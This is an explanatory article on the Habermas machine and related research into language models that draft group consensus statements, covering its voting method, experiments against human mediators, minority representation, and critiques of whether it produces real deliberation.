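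An appendix to the 2025 version weakens the case further. The researchers used another model, Gemma 2 9B, and compared the methods on three measures, including rankings by GPT-4.1 on behalf of each member. Choosing the best of 50 finished drafts beat beam search on all three. Beam search did worse when it kept eight unfinished statements than when it kept four. An unfinished sentence can look unpromising just before the qualification that would make it acceptable. So the older method of choosing among complete drafts may work well if there are enough of them, although it lacks the step-by-step structure that makes the lottery's guarantee possible.

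Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, keep the finished drafts and give minorities a formal power to block some of them. A subgroup can block a draft if its members all prefer the same alternatives to it and those alternatives make up a large enough share of the batch. Smaller subgroups need a larger share. With five people and 16 drafts, one person is 20% of the group and can block any draft they rank below more than 80% of the batch, which means their three least favourite. Two people together can block a draft if they both prefer the same ten others to it.

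Chooi and colleagues also ask whether 16 drafts are enough to represent everything the model might have written. They use ε to measure how far a statement falls short of the ideal. It is roughly the share of people who would have to be ignored so that nobody could block the statement. By their formula, a batch of 16 has at least a 95% chance of containing a statement with an ε of about 0.19 or less. Identifying that draft can take many more samples, because the number needed grows with 1/ε² in the worst case. Their experiments used preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people, so it is still unclear how much the blocking power would matter to a real group.

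### Limits of the 2022 study

Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have confused quality with agreement. People tend to find a statement better written when they like its conclusion. This makes the two ratings less distinct, and Chinchilla's fine-tuning examples may have been chosen partly because participants liked their conclusions.

All the participants were crowd workers in the UK, and the questions concerned British debates. The participants were not a representative sample of the country, and they had little at stake in the outcome. Residents arguing about a road outside their own homes might be less willing to accept a well-phrased compromise.

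The groups were also small. One paragraph can mention the main concerns of five people, but not of five thousand. To address this, Boehmer and colleagues' system writes a short list of statements instead of a single consensus statement. The statements may contradict one another, and each gets a share of the available words in proportion to its support. If 90% of people hold one view and 10% hold the opposite, the first view gets 90% of the space. This represents a large population more faithfully, but it doesn't reduce the disagreement.

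The system does not check facts. The reward model predicts agreement, so a draft can score higher for including a false claim that everyone in the group believes or for leaving out a truth they dislike. If all five members overestimate how much money a tax would raise, the winning statement may repeat the error in more confident prose than any of them used.

Bakker and colleagues also warn about misuse. An organisation could present a model's statement as the settled view of a group whose members never discussed it, or use a system that predicts agreement to find the most persuasive wording for a position it had already chosen. The later Habermas machine replaced the averaging of scores with ranked voting, but this doesn't prevent someone from exaggerating what the vote means. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) notes that large technology companies funded many such projects and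 that some people might therefore dismiss them as "democracy-washing", but it assesses the projects on their merits. Blair and Larson recommend that groups treat model-written statements as material for further discussion until researchers understand the methods better, and that nobody treat them as binding decisions.

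## The Habermas machine: how it works, how it was tested and what critics say

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) added a comparison with human mediators and a round of written criticism and revision, both of which the 2022 study lacked. They also replaced the averaging of predicted scores with a vote. They named the system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will agree.

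### A round with the machine

1. Each member of a group of about five spends five minutes writing an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion is 65 words long.
2. The machine drafts 16 candidate statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings. It does this four times to produce a shortlist of four.
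3. The members rank the shortlist themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
4. Each member writes a critique of the winner. The machine reads the critiques along with the opinions and the winning statement, and produces revised statements, which the members rank in turn.
5. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes. Members write in private and never talk to one another. Human mediators sometimes use a similar method, called caucus mediation, in which they meet each party separately before proposing a text.

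Both of the machine's models are still versions of Chinchilla, and the reward model is much smaller, with 1.4 billion parameters. Tessler and colleagues split people's rankings into pairs and used the Bradley-Terry formula to train the reward model on them. The model still gives each draft a score for each member, but the machine now uses only the order of those scores.

In 2022, fine-tuning the writing model mattered much more than reranking its drafts, but the later tests apparently reversed this. Tessler and co-authors report in the essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. They also report that the small reward model outperformed a much larger general-purpose model that had only been prompted for the task, which they attribute to the reward model's training on human preferences.

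### Why the machine holds a vote

Averaging predicted scores works only if different people's scores are comparable, as Bakker and colleagues had assumed. The essay calls this assumption questionable and adds that averaging may reward people who overstate how much they like or dislike an option. Rankings avoid the comparison because a member who detests a draft and one who mildly dislikes it can both put it last, and their ballots count equally.

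The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. A draft that beats every other draft head to head wins. Sometimes no draft does, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose nine people prefer A to B by 6 to 3, B to C by 7 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its weakest victory. The chain from A to C through B has a strength of 6, the number of votes for A over B. C's direct win over A has only 5 votes, so A finishes ahead of C. A also finishes ahead of B, because B's only chain to A runs through C and has a strength of 5, so A wins.

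The other reason for choosing this rule was that near-duplicate drafts do not split the vote. Such duplicates are likely when one model writes 16 drafts from the same opinions. Suppose three people in a group of five want lower speed limits only near schools, and the machine has written three slightly different versions of this proposal. The other two want lower limits everywhere, which is proposed in one draft. If only first choices counted and the three people each picked a different version, the draft for lower limits everywhere would win with two votes. In pairwise comparisons, it loses to each of the three versions by 3 to 2.

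### Against human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training in writing group statements and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the machine and one from the mediator. They preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

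Unlike the opinion writers of 2022, these mediators attempted the same task as the machine, but they were amateurs, and professionals might have done better. The experiment also left out the critique round, so it didn't test how human mediators would have used the group's objections. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but after adjusting for length, the researchers still found that people endorsed the machine's statements more strongly.

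155 raters who had not taken part in the discussions found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The machine's advantage in quality over these mediators was therefore modest, but its advantage in speed was larger, since it needed seconds and they needed several minutes.

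### What the critiques added

Three more sets of participants, 1,692 people in all, went through the full procedure. They preferred the revised statement to the original in 68%, 64% and 66% of choices.

People might prefer a revised statement simply because it comes later and they have put work into it. To check, the researchers ran the procedure with another 245 people, who all wrote critiques and then ranked new statements, some from a machine that had been given the critiques and some from a machine that had not. The statements that drew on the critiques ranked higher, again after allowing for length. So the content of the critiques improved the statements, beyond any effect of people feeling consulted.

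### Did people move closer together?

Before and after the discussions, participants rated their agreement with a position statement on each question. The researchers turned these ratings into an index of group agreement, which is the gap between the percentage on one side and the percentage on the other. In a group of five, a four-to-one split scores 60 (80 − 20), a three-to-two split scores 20, and a unanimous group scores 100.

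The index rose by about eight points on average in the three sets of participants. One person joining the majority in a group split three to two adds 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. After 60% of rounds, participants reported that their view had stayed the same, and after 30%, that it had moved closer to the group's.

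To test whether learning what other people think could account for some of the convergence, the researchers had 372 people read and rate one another's opinions without seeing any group statement. Agreement in these groups did not change. An exploratory analysis of the human-mediator experiment found convergence similar to the machine's in rounds where the mediator's statement won. This suggests that a good shared statement brings people together whoever writes it, and that the machine's main contribution is to supply one cheaply.

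### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants were crowd workers, as in 2022. To test the machine with a more representative group, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies. It selected 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in spring 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony or fact-finding stage.

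Agreement within groups rose by a similar amount. Because every group discussed the same nine questions, the researchers could also see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions, and it was strongest for the first two in the table.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
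| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit did not move at all. The shifts on other issues could mean that people who think a question through tend to reach similar conclusions, as Habermas proposed, or that the language model was biased and pushed every group the same way. The researchers tested the second explanation by checking whether groups whose statements leaned further towards "agree" than their members' opinions also moved further in that direction. They found no reliable link. This counts against bias in the statements' overall position, but the test would not detect bias in which arguments the statements included. All the assembly's groups used the machine, so it is also impossible to tell how far views would have shifted without it.

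### Minority voices

Tessler and colleagues measured how much the minority influenced each group statement. They used a language model to convert opinions and statements into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and placed each text on a line between "Yes, I agree" and "No, I disagree". They then calculated what mixture of majority and minority opinions would produce the group statement's position on that line.

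In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average and had a proportional weight of 0.29 in the first statements. Its weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques. According to the researchers, the first statement leans towards the majority, the minority objects, and the revision incorporates the objections. Even so, the majority grew more often than the minority did, in 29% to 32% of rounds compared with 20% to 26%.

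Chooi and colleagues object that these weights are averages, which guarantee nothing for the minority in any particular group, and that the Schulze method is "inherently majoritarian". For example, suppose three people rank the drafts A, C, B, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so A wins, although two of the five people like it least. C is nobody's last choice and seems the more natural common ground, but it cannot win because the method doesn't account for how badly the losing side does.

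The veto described earlier, which they propose as an alternative, would select C. Two people out of five can block any draft if they both prefer more than 60% of the drafts to it. In this example, two people prefer both B and C, two-thirds of the drafts, to A, so they can block A. The other three can block B in the same way. No subgroup can block C.

They also object to how the Schulze method treats duplicates. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements that everyone finds interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the method selects it, because the 99 neutral statements count for no more than one would. Under the veto rule, even a small minority could block the insult, because its members prefer almost every other statement. The Schulze method's protection against vote-splitting is also guaranteed only for drafts that every voter treats alike,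 and the machine's drafts will often be similar without meeting that condition.

It is less clear how often this would matter. In simulations on abortion by Chooi and colleagues, the winner's ε, their measure of how far a statement falls short of common ground, averaged about 0.01 for the Schulze method, less than 0.001 for a veto rule and 0.06 for a statement picked at random. So the Schulze method usually found a statement close to common ground, though it doesn't guarantee one. A guarantee matters most in the rare group with a determined majority, where an average weight of 0.36 is also least reassuring.

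The evidence has another gap, because a position on a line from "agree" to "disagree" does not capture a person's reasons. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the study of large-scale summaries discussed earlier, looked at people with unusual reasons as well as those who felt outnumbered. One participant supported tariffs because they might restart conversations about race. On a scale from 0 to 1, the summaries' average representation score was about 0.03 to 0.04 lower for such outliers than for other people. For the self-described minority, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on the question about AI. The two groups hardly overlapped. These gaps are small, and the models had no election or critique round to correct them. But if the Habermas machine kept a person's position and dropped their unusual argument for it, the 2024 measure would probably not detect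 the loss.

### Does approval show that people reasoned together?

Most of the evidence for the machine consists of people's ratings and rankings of statements. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that such evidence cannot show whether participants worked through their differences or the machine simply found wording that nobody minded. He calls the 2024 result "underdetermined", meaning that both accounts fit the data, but does not claim that it is wrong.

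Flechtner proposes a test that could separate them, the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Before and after a discussion, participants rate a list of considerations, such as safety or cost, and rank some policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are, each as a correlation. The index is

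1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

If two people weigh the considerations in opposite ways and want opposite policies, the gap is small and they score well, because their disagreement makes sense given what each cares about. If they share concerns but still want opposite policies, the gap is large, which suggests that at least one of them has not connected their reasons to their conclusion. In twelve human assemblies, the index rose by about 0.10 on average. A rise after sessions with the Habermas machine would provide evidence of reasoning, which approval ratings cannot.

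The rest of Flechtner's evidence is less directly relevant to the machine. He had groups of AI agents deliberate with each other and found that their index barely improved. The Habermas machine, however, mediates between people, who supply the opinions and cast the final votes.

In the 2024 experiments, the more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more their later views reflected what other members had thought at the start. So members did influence one another through the statements, though good wording could have persuaded them as easily as good reasons. In surveys described in the 2026 essay, participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

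Henrik Skaug Sætra, in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, doubts that isolated people exchanging text with a machine are deliberating. He points out that the study did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another. Tessler and co-authors accept in the essay that private mediation may lose the trust and empathy of a face-to-face meeting. They reply that it also frees people from the pressure to say what others approve of, and that it is an open empirical question whether a good proposal needs those personal ties. Such ties may matter as much as the wording of the proposal when participants are neighbours who must keep living near each other after the vote.

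### Is consensus the right aim?

Another objection would hold even if the machine worked perfectly. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), draws on Habermas's own theory to question what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. As Zaghouani (2026) summarises the argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Habermas treats consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not as a goal that discussion should be organised to produce. On this view, people need some common ground before they can argue properly, and a system that searches for the most acceptable text may cut the argument short. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, makes the related complaint that the design gives humans a secondary role.

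Tessler and colleagues had anticipated part of this, writing that a group statement need not express a single view and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". The essay goes further and suggests statements of the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which could set the agenda for a later negotiation or vote. It treats the machine's output as a non-binding proposal that people can amend or reject.

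This answers the objection to how people might use the machine better than the objection to how it was built. The reward model learned which statements people agree with. A clear account of a disagreement can score well on that measure, but so can a vague sentence that hides it, and the voting rule doesn't favour the clear account. To make the machine map disagreements, a developer would probably have to collect ratings of how well it did so.

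### From five people to a thousand

The machine's main promise is scale, since a human mediator can manage five opinions but not a thousand. The 2024 experiments did not test this, because no group had more than five members contributing opinions. Newer language models can read a thousand opinions at once, but the essay warns that seeking endorsement from so many people might produce short, bland statements. It also warns that it would be hard to check whether the machine had made up some of the opinions in them.

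Tessler and co-authors propose merging small groups in stages. A thousand residents would start at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine these statements ten at a time, and finally combine the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage and see where a point had dropped out.

The plan is untested, and the essay calls for trials in real settings. Minorities could be at particular risk. If 20% of residents hold a view and are spread evenly, each table of ten would include two of them. If each table's statement leaned even slightly towards the other eight, all ten statements entering the next stage would lean the same way, and the minority's critiques would have to survive two more rounds of merging. The experiments also don't show how people would behave with something to gain. Ranked ballots limit the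 effect of exaggeration, but a participant could still write a misleading opinion to steer the drafts, and the essay lists this among the problems that need research.

In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), including Michiel Bakker, tried another way to scale up. On their public platform, an AI agent interviews its user, then writes opinions and ranks statements on the user's behalf, and the Schulze method is used to pick the winner. People no longer have to be present, but their agents may fail to convey their views. Opinions that agents wrote without interviewing their users on the topic resembled one another more than those written after such an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without that interview began with the same four words.
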